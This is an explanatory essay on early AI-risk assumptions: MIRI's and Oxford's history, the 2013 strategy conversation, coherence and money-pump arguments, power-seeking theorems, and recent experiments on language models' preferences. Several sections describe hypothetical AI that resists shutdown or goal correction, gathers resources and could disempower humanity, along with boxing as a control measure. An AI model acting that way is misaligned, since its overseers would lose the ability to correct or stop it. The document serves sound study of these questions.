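# Early assumptions about AI risk that were later abandoned or revised

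## Who made these assumptions, and how to judge them now

Much of the early research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), from about 2000 to 2015, came from two small institutes, one in California and one at Oxford, and from the writers around them. They wanted to know what would follow if someone built an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, which the field now calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. No such machine existed to experiment on, so they had to make assumptions about what kind of machine it would be, who would build it, how fast it would improve, whether anyone could contain it and whether the public would care. Today's leading AI systems are large language models, neural networks that companies train first to predict text and then to be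 useful. These models fit some of the early assumptions badly, and researchers have since abandoned or revised many of them.

### The people and the institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the older of the two, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who worked outside universities, developed most of its early theory.

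MIRI has revised its assumptions several times. By its own account, its founders set out to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption within about three years, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence with good goals from the start. (The wider problem of making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend came to be called alignment more than a decade later.) From 2006 to 2012 the staff mostly built a community, through Yudkowsky's blog posts, the website LessWrong that grew out of them and a yearly conference. In 2013 MIRI shifted its focus to mathematical research. It added research closer to engineering in 2017, but by 2020 its leaders doubted that any of its research would produce results in time. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication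 first, and it now calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves alignment.

Yudkowsky freely revised his own work. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features that a benevolent AI would need, but by 2013 he was calling it "horrible".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-standing member, the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, but the chapter on AI kept growing. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the institute's ideas to far more readers. According to the institute's archived website, the Faculty of Philosophy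 froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The critic Robin Hanson matters as much as the founders. An economist at George Mason University and a research associate of the Oxford institute, he argued at length with Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI would improve. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a fast takeoff, a jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or months.

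Holden Karnofsky came to the subject from charity evaluation. He had co-founded GiveWell, and in 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. One of his objections, set out for discussion in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it tries to maximize. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky thanked him for a detailed and well-meant criticism and then disputed it. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. By July 2022 it had given the institute he had criticized, since renamed MIRI, more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

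### The conversation of 27 October 2013

In the year after that exchange, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky debated the matter in person. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was also there, as were Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later led the AI company Anthropic.

They recorded much of what they said. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, and the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, runs to 62 pages. Both need some care as evidence. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, partly for clarity and partly for privacy. Steinhardt drafted the summary, Yudkowsky thought it put several of his views poorly and wrote replacements, and the group dropped a couple of points because it could not agree on the wording. The result is a version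 that five people found acceptable. Still, it is years older than the systems that tested the assumptions, so nobody could shape his remarks to fit those systems.

Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. As Yudkowsky described the strategy, civilization was not handling the problem and he did not expect it to start, so the mission was to "just go do it" by gathering people who could plot out the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them.

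The other three questioned nearly every part of this. Karnofsky remarked that everyone had been talking as if someone would one day give a finished AI its utility function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it) and then press "go". He expected many chances for testing before any such moment. When they discussed a system that only answers questions, Amodei said its users could always shut it off. Yudkowsky asked what they would do if the system predicted that shutting it off would end in catastrophe.

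They also disagreed about who should do the work. Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for MIRI's team and wanted an academic field on the scale of string theory to work on it. Muehlhauser granted that it was "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a nonprofit could build a safe AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one. As for governments, Karnofsky said that powerful people listen once someone tells them a technology has military implications, while Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain the issue to politicians.

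No one in the discussion described a language model. Yudkowsky assumed that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Muehlhauser came closer when he guessed that the quickest route to AGI was a clumsy mix of machine learning and narrow algorithms. He added that anyone who put safety first would build something very different, which was a large part of MIRI's reason for starting from theory.

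### What they assumed, and how it hung together

The plans of the period relied on eight assumptions in particular. In the table, an expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility.

| Assumption | What its holders drew from it |
|---|---|
| An advanced AI would be an expected-utility maximizer | Slightly wrong goals could be fatal, and the AI would resist correction |
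| Programmers would have to specify human values | Someone must work out a theory of those values before the AI exists |
| A small team could build AGI | A tiny institute could affect the outcome directly |
| A careful team should build it first | Talent and money should give one project a head start |
| Operators could keep an AI cut off from the world except for a narrow channel to them ("boxing") | There is a fallback if alignment is unfinished |
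| Alignment must be solved before AGI arrives | Basic research cannot wait for real systems to study |
| Safety would cost a great deal in performance, money or time (a high "alignment tax") | Careless projects win by default |
| Publicity would do little good and might do harm | Recruit researchers, not voters, and be careful what to publish |

Most of these assumptions depend on one another, and MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) explains the links most clearly. It argues that a smart enough AI could quickly reach a very high level of intelligence by improving its own algorithms, or buying or stealing computing time, and reinvesting the gains. Such an AI could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it a reason to acquire matter and energy. Human values, in its account, are complex and fragile, so a goal system that is 90 percent right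 would not deliver 90 percent of the value, just as dialing nine out of ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the person being called.

From there MIRI argued that a safe AI takes extra work. Its builders have to get the goals right and make the rest of the system clean enough that those goals survive a very long series of self-modifications. A less careful project can skip this work and finish sooner. MIRI therefore argued that researchers should start on the foundations as early as possible, and that a careful project needs a deliberately planned advantage over its competitors.

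Most of the assumptions in the table follow from combining a fast takeoff with a single-minded maximizer. If one AI goes from unimpressive to unbeatable in a few weeks, rivals have no time to catch up, and the team that built it determines the outcome, however small that team is. The builders may not see the first serious fault until the AI is stronger than they are, and by then it is too late to fix, because a maximizer with the wrong goal has a reason to stop them from changing that goal. Public debate doesn't help either, because voters and legislators respond to events, usually over years, and in this scenario no event worth responding to comes before the decisive one.

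Yudkowsky pointed out this dependence himself in 2013. He said he would have been much more optimistic about civilization's ability to cope if he had expected a series of AI disasters, each worse than the last, that people could plot on "neat charts". Steinhardt questioned the mechanism behind the takeoff because he thought AIs below human level would not have a huge effect on the development of their successors.

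Anyone who abandons the assumption of a fast takeoff therefore has to reconsider almost every other assumption, though not necessarily reject it. Alignment might still have to come first if AI improves slowly but its faults stay hidden. A careful team might still be worth having because it could influence other builders, even if it could not decide the outcome alone.

### Two questions and four verdicts

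Whether an assumption was true is a separate question from whether people had good reasons to drop it, since people can drop a false assumption for bad reasons.

An assumption can be judged *refuted*, *bypassed*, *narrowed* or *open*. Suppose a couple assume that the river beside their house floods every spring. If ten springs pass without a flood, the assumption is *refuted*, because events have shown it to be false. If they sell the house before the first spring, it is *bypassed*, because circumstances changed before it could be tested. If the river floods only in wet years and only as far as the cellar, it is *narrowed*, because it is true of fewer cases than they claimed. If only one dry spring has passed, it is still *open*.

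Whether people were right to drop a precaution against AI risk depends on their reasons for dropping it, even if the harm never occurs. If the predicted harm has repeatedly failed to appear, that is a good reason, but the effort involved and ridicule from others are not.

People sometimes abandon assumptions about AI risk without disproving them. Funders change their priorities, companies find that an assumption stands in the way of a product, and ideas go out of fashion before anyone has answered them. Assumptions about machines that nobody built are especially easy to mistake for refuted ones, but nobody has learned how those machines would behave, and someone may still build them. The opposite mistake is to blame people for not knowing the future. An assumption can turn out false and still have been reasonable in 2005, when nothing like today's systems existed to test it against.

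### Who held an assumption, and how firmly

Some well-known "early assumptions" are caricatures, such as the idea that early writers feared an AI too stupid to tell happiness from a smile. Yudkowsky gave a similar example in the 2013 conversation. An AI makes people happy while its only way to do so is to make them smile, then covers everything in smiley faces once it can produce smiles directly. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that an AI with such a brittle picture of the world would not get very far. Yudkowsky replied that it "totally understood the difference". In his story, the programmers had misunderstood the AI, because they had watched it behave well thousands of times without knowing its goal.

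Even people who heard these views firsthand could misread them in this way. MIRI had drawn attention to the "Löbian obstacle", a puzzle in mathematical logic about how a reasoning system could trust a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky told the group that it might turn out to be no obstacle to AI at all, and that he valued it because it was crisp enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt admitted that he had heard this several times before and had always thought Yudkowsky meant the obstacle was small. Since even a well-informed listener could make this mistake, thirdhand summaries deserve some suspicion.

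The early writers also disagreed among themselves. Hanson disputed that takeoff would be fast, and Bostrom's book allowed for a slow one. Eric Drexler, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, criticized the habit of picturing advanced AI as an agent with goals. Sandberg dates the main statement of that criticism to 2019. Inside MIRI, Muehlhauser said Yudkowsky's expectations were concentrated on certain developments, while his own were more spread out.

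Yudkowsky also held some views more firmly than others. He thought it improbable but possible that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI. He said his jaw would drop if someone told him that the intelligence explosion was the wrong thing to worry about. But people tend to remember a confident claim as a tentative one after it has failed, so what they wrote and said at the time is better evidence of how sure they were than what they recall.

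## The argument that advanced AI would maximize a utility function

Early writers on AI risk mostly pictured an advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer. They thought that any other way of choosing would put an agent at a disadvantage, and that this would push any sufficiently capable agent toward maximization, whatever its original design.

### Expected utility and the theorem behind it

Suppose that an action *a* can lead to any of *n* outcomes, that the agent gives these outcomes the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and that its utility function *u* assigns each outcome a number. The expected utility of the action is

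EU(a) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An expected utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes an action with the highest total. Yudkowsky's tutorial *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of an agent that values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to flip a fair coin in exchange for an apple, paying one orange for heads and three plums for tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple, so the agent accepts. Only the relative sizes of the utilities matter, so doubling them all or adding a million to each would not change the agent's choices.

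In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents fit this description. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
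- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and worse than Y when the chance of X is small enough.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks all lotteries as the agent does. The theorem is therefore a result about how to describe preferences. It doesn't specify what the agent wants or require the agent to calculate anything. If an agent violates an axiom, no utility function can represent its preferences in this way, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent would lose money or be harmed in any other way.

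### Money pumps

The usual answer to that further question is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap that gets it something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays $1 each time. It ends up with A again, but $3 poorer than if it had refused to trade.

Violations of independence can also lose an agent money, though less obviously. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the second choice is the first preceded by a coin flip that may end the game with nothing. Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump with a switch that selects the gamble. Before the coin flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to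 the $5 million gamble. If the game continues, the player faces the first choice, prefers the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

Yudkowsky presented these examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs, and conceded that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. He concluded that if people cannot see a powerful AI defeating its own purposes, it will look to them, at least approximately, like an expected-utility maximizer.

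### From consistency to the pursuit of resources

Combined with a claim about what maximizers do, the coherence argument runs as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms is liable to accept sure losses.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not go on accepting such losses.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore choose as an expected-utility maximizer would.
4. A maximizer of almost any goal has reason to gather resources, protect itself and stop others from changing its goal.

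The claim about losses seems to go back to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The claim about resources and self-protection is best known from his *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and a 2012 paper by Bostrom, who called it "instrumental convergence".

In Bostrom's stock example, an agent that wants to make paperclips cannot make any after someone switches it off. If someone changes its goal to minimizing paperclips, there will probably be fewer of them, so by its present goal it should prevent the change. More energy, money and computing power would let it make more paperclips. The same reasoning applies to other goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but the two are still rivals if each project might fail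 for lack of energy.

This is why the early writers thought a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. A maximizer could harm people without hating them if its goal required the same matter and energy they needed.

### Does an inconsistent agent have to lose?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He went through the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found none proving that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. The Dutch book arguments do, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Yudkowsky had said that the real argument was the complete class theorem, a result about which decision rules can be beaten by another rule. But Thornley points out that this theorem assumes the agent's preferences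 are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference between two things, in reply to the thought that completeness is trivial because an agent that has to choose will always choose something. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap cannot be an expected-utility maximizer, because a maximizer assigns each option a number and so must either prefer the option with the higher number or be indifferent between options with equal numbers.

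Such agents also face a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers the egg to a slightly damaged egg, but has a gap between either egg and the album. It might swap the good egg for the album and then the album for the damaged egg, ending up with something worse than it started with. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent from every pump of this kind. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them, the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

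His argument shows that an agent can avoid trading in circles without ranking all its options on one scale, though an agent with circular preferences would still trade in circles. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructed money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but the arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three fail too.

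Some readers of *There are no coherence theorems* were unconvinced. In the forum discussion, one called the title plainly wrong and asked for a stronger case against completeness itself. Real agents also seldom know every trade in advance, so an agent following the policy might find that everything still on offer is worse than something it has passed up. An agent that refuses the good egg, takes the album and then refuses the damaged egg behaves just like a maximizer that values the album most. Thornley's agent may therefore be hard to tell from a maximizer in any single run of choices, but it is still a counterexample, which is enough to refute a claim of necessity.

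Incomplete preferences may even be desirable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting alignment data, which makes people pick the better of two answers even when they find them incomparable. According to the paper, an AI that assists people whose values compete should drop completeness and keep a separate score for each value.

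The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without acting as a maximizer. A money pump works only if someone offers the right trades in the right order, so an agent that never meets such a trader, or refuses to deal with one, keeps its money. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) cites Thornley and Bales and shares their skepticism. He still assumes maximization in his own model because it is the standard assumption in AI safety research.

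### A maximizer of what?

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted for the sake of argument that capable agents would look like maximizers, but argued that nothing follows from this, because every possible behavior maximizes some utility function. Given a list of what an agent would do after each possible history of the world, we can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what is listed and 0 whenever it does anything else. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other behavior can do better.

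By this construction, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither gathers resources or resists anyone. The agent in the money pump also counts as a maximizer if it values the whole sequence of trades. Similarly, a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they began with less money, but would not usually be considered exploited by the airline, because they valued the trip.

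Shah's construction works because it assigns utilities to whole histories rather than to states of the world at a given moment. Utilities over states are more restrictive, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to have them. This also weakens the warning about slightly wrong goals. A utility function over histories that wrongly assigns a 1 to one history in which someone stubs a toe is slightly wrong but does almost no harm. The frightening cases all involve an error about some broad feature of the world that the agent is trying to bring about. Omohundro assumed from the outset that an AI would have goals of this kind. He used "artificial intelligence" to mean a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world".

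Shah agreed that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitches. His point was that the case for danger needs such facts about builders, because they cannot be derived from the mathematics. They are not hard to find. If developers train an AI by scoring the results of its actions, going around in circles will usually score worse than going straight to the result, so training will favor behavior aimed at results. This is a decent argument for expecting goal-directed AI, but it differs from the one that started with the axioms because it depends on how developers train their systems.

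The most developed reply to Shah is *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace grants that consistency rules out no behavior but objects that it can still make some behaviors more likely than others. She argues that what is going on inside the agent also matters, and gives the example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to move once the couple settles the argument.

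Grace's example of an AI in the second position is an assistant that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it had at $5. If the assistant actually wants its user to have both a gym and money, but weighs the two differently from one choice to the next, both it and the people who built it have a reason to correct the inconsistency, even though an observer could always suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. Competition from less wasteful systems would add pressure to correct it. Grace expects such corrections to produce a more consistent version of the original agent, rather than one that values elaborate sequences of twitches. Since inconsistency wastes effort, the corrected agent would also pursue its goals more forcefully.

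Grace calls this a pressure of unknown strength and does not claim that advanced AI will end up as a maximizer. Humans have been under the same pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently between the gambles with the millions. An agent can also try to correct an inconsistency and remain inconsistent. In her 2022 essay, Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences still form a circle.

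The coherence argument therefore fails to prove that capable agents must be dangerous maximizers. It still supports the weaker claim that agents face some pressure to be consistent, but nobody has measured how strong that pressure is or how consistent it would make a given system.

### Capable systems that are not maximizers

Karnofsky pointed out in 2012 that a route planner can be excellent at its job without wanting anything. In 2019, Eric Drexler made a broader version of this argument: highly capable AI could come as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task, with no single agent pursuing its own goals across all of them.

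Grace asks how much goal-seeking such systems would need. No physical system can be a true maximizer, because the calculation is intractable, so she uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal without truly maximizing. Her simplest example is a robot controlled by a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough rules, it might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so. Nothing would push it toward consistency unless some of its rules led it to revise them.

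Customer demand would partly determine whether companies would be content with such systems. A system with goals is more valuable because its user can state an objective and leave the planning to it. But if maximizers tend to produce terrible results whenever their goals are slightly off, they will also produce many smaller disappointments, and customers will avoid them. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favor an intermediate degree of goal-seeking, though probably more than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the customer.

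Tarsney counters Drexler's picture by noting that developers can embed a language model in a larger system that takes an objective in plain words, makes a plan and carries it out. Such agents can replace human labor, which gives companies a strong reason to build them. Owners who want to stop supervising each step can therefore turn a system of bounded services into something more like an agent, though that does not make it a maximizer.

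Language models have nevertheless made the assumption look less plausible. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay by a reader who came late to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues that the book's case for danger relies heavily on expected-utility maximization, partly because it was much harder to imagine a general intelligence that worked any other way when the book appeared. That is a fair reason to give the assumption less weight than people did in 2014, but it does not refute it. A language model might still contain or develop something that works like a maximizer, and only experiments on the models can settle that.

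### Would a maximizer seek power?

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if an advanced AI were a maximizer, the argument that it would cause disaster conflates three claims. The first is that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and the second is that many agents would actually pursue power. The case for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

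A defender can answer that a maximizer's utility function already includes everything it cares about. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because his concern for others outweighs the money. An agent with too little concern for others would not have this reason to hold back. This is a good answer, but it means that maximization alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. The agent must also care too little about people, and whether it would depends on how an AI gets its goals.

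Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, V\*(s) is the total reward the agent can get from that state by acting optimally, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still get, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power is roughly the agent's ability to do well across the goals it might have.

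Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions, and that moving toward more options is usually the best choice. They defined "most" by counting the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six orders. A patient agent shuts down in the two orders that give shutdown the highest reward, and enters the room in the other four.

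Thorstad shows how fragile this counting is with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to go there. Replying that a sensible agent would see all ten states as much the same means giving up the method of counting states, which the conclusion about shutdown relied on. Thorstad adds that an actual agent maximizes its own rewards, not rearranged versions of them, so the count is weak evidence about any particular agent unless its builders could easily have given it one of the rearranged versions instead.

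The objection is strong against the theorem but weaker against the informal argument. If an agent wants a specific outcome in the world and is best placed to bring it about, it has a reason to stay switched on no matter how one counts the states.

Tarsney defends a version of the informal claim. He models ignorance of an agent's goals as a random choice of utility function, with no outcome favored over any other, and finds that power is useful for most such functions on several definitions of power. But he also shows that it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, and in those cases the tendency to seek power doesn't help predict its choice. Predictions are better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Early writers imagined this situation when they assumed a fast takeoff, so the argument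 for resource-seeking is strongest under that assumption and weaker for an AI with many rivals of similar strength.

### Three claims in one word

When early writers called an advanced AI a maximizer, they were often making three claims that each need their own evidence: that it has goals, that it maximizes, and that what it maximizes is unbounded and long-term.

One can easily show that it is useful to describe an AI as having goals. One can predict a chess program's moves by assuming it is trying to win, and even a thermostat behaves a little as if it wanted the room at 68 degrees.

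Grace imagines a series of thermostats that go to ever greater lengths to keep a room at the right temperature. The first ones control the windows, and the last ones pay for research, influence the owner's culture and build a mining empire. An AI could make shrewd plans for a supermarket chain and still be far from maximizing a utility function in this way. It would act like someone trying to make the chain profitable, and would not consider manipulating everyone's brain to get more sales.

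Even a perfect maximizer may care only about the near future. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend that time raising money for better chess training. Giving an agent a short horizon is a stronger safeguard than limiting how much it wants, since most ways of gaining power take time to pay off. An agent that wants a single cup of coffee might still guard the coffee machine to raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent.

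Even if the coherence argument is sound, it supports only the claim that an advanced AI would maximize a utility function. An agent can be perfectly consistent and care about nothing beyond this afternoon, so long-term goals would have to come from another source. For example, a company might train an AI to increase the company's revenue over many years, or training might produce long-term goals unintentionally.

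## Whether today's AI models behave like maximizers

Developers build a large language model in stages, and they don't write a utility function into it at any stage. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, as an algorithm adjusts the billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a pass.

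Training uses many scores, but they are tools for changing the model and do not automatically become its goals. A pupil whose teacher marks down every spelling mistake will probably learn to spell, but may or may not come to care about marks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a reward model, which developers train to predict what people will like, with the values of the language model it helps to train. Training might still unintentionally produce something that works like a utility function, so researchers have looked for one in models' behavior.

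### Do their preferences fit together?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers, using the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

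Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies from one query to the next, and Φ turns the gap between two outcomes' averages into a probability. Two outcomes with the same average get 50 percent each.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples, compared with the quarter expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as an expected-utility maximizer would. Some of the preferences were objectionable. GPT-4o, for example, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, which probably nobody at OpenAI intended.

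This is the best evidence that language models have something like a utility function. But it consists mostly of one-letter answers to questions about imaginary outcomes, and a model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about.

The answers might also depend on how the researchers asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models changed many of their answers to an opinion survey when the order of the options was reversed or when they had to reply with an option's label instead of its full text. That alone does not show that models lack values, since people's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out. In *Utility Engineering*, moreover, rephrasing or translating the questions changed the rankings little.

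They held up less well when the surrounding task changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models such choices, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. In a companion test that asked one model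 to compare countries, changing the task shifted the choices significantly in 37 percent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in only 10 percent.

A maximizer's goals should not depend on whether it is writing an essay or a video script. But a model whose output varies with the task may still have stable goals, just as a speechwriter who works for both parties may have firm opinions of her own. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

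Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether AI models' preferences carry over to new cases. If a model would rather have a clean river than a new library, it should also choose an even cleaner river over the library. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had the models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A series of seven versions passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model set-ups, an average of 59.5 percent of series passed. The models could tell which version was better, since they picked it 97 percent of the time when shown two versions side by side.

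The test is harsh because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Most of the series did rise overall. But larger models did not reliably do better, which is more damaging to the maximizer assumption. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 percent. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason first raised their scores at every size, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that Mazeika and colleagues found, though Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes comparisons by size less clear.

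Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, which none of the tests above did. They first ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94 percent of further choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

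The models could have written better, since judges preferred their entries 77 percent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The entries got worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. So the models responded to the stakes described in the prompt, but their own rankings had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. A model might have doubted that the sponsor existed, and writing quality is only one kind of effort. Even so, this is the most informative of the preference experiments, because the early writers feared an AI that would act on its utility function, and these models had coherent rankings but didn't detectably act on them. The result also fits earlier work, cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), in which models' stated values differed substantially from their choices.

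### Consistent errors and random ones

A maximizer with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models do. Suppose a model answers one question thirty times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias, and if its wrong answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. The paper measures the share that comes from variance:

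error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means that all the errors are consistent, and a value of 1 means that none are. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even for repeated attempts at the same question, where the longer attempts were more scattered but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered errors on the hardest ones. The paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

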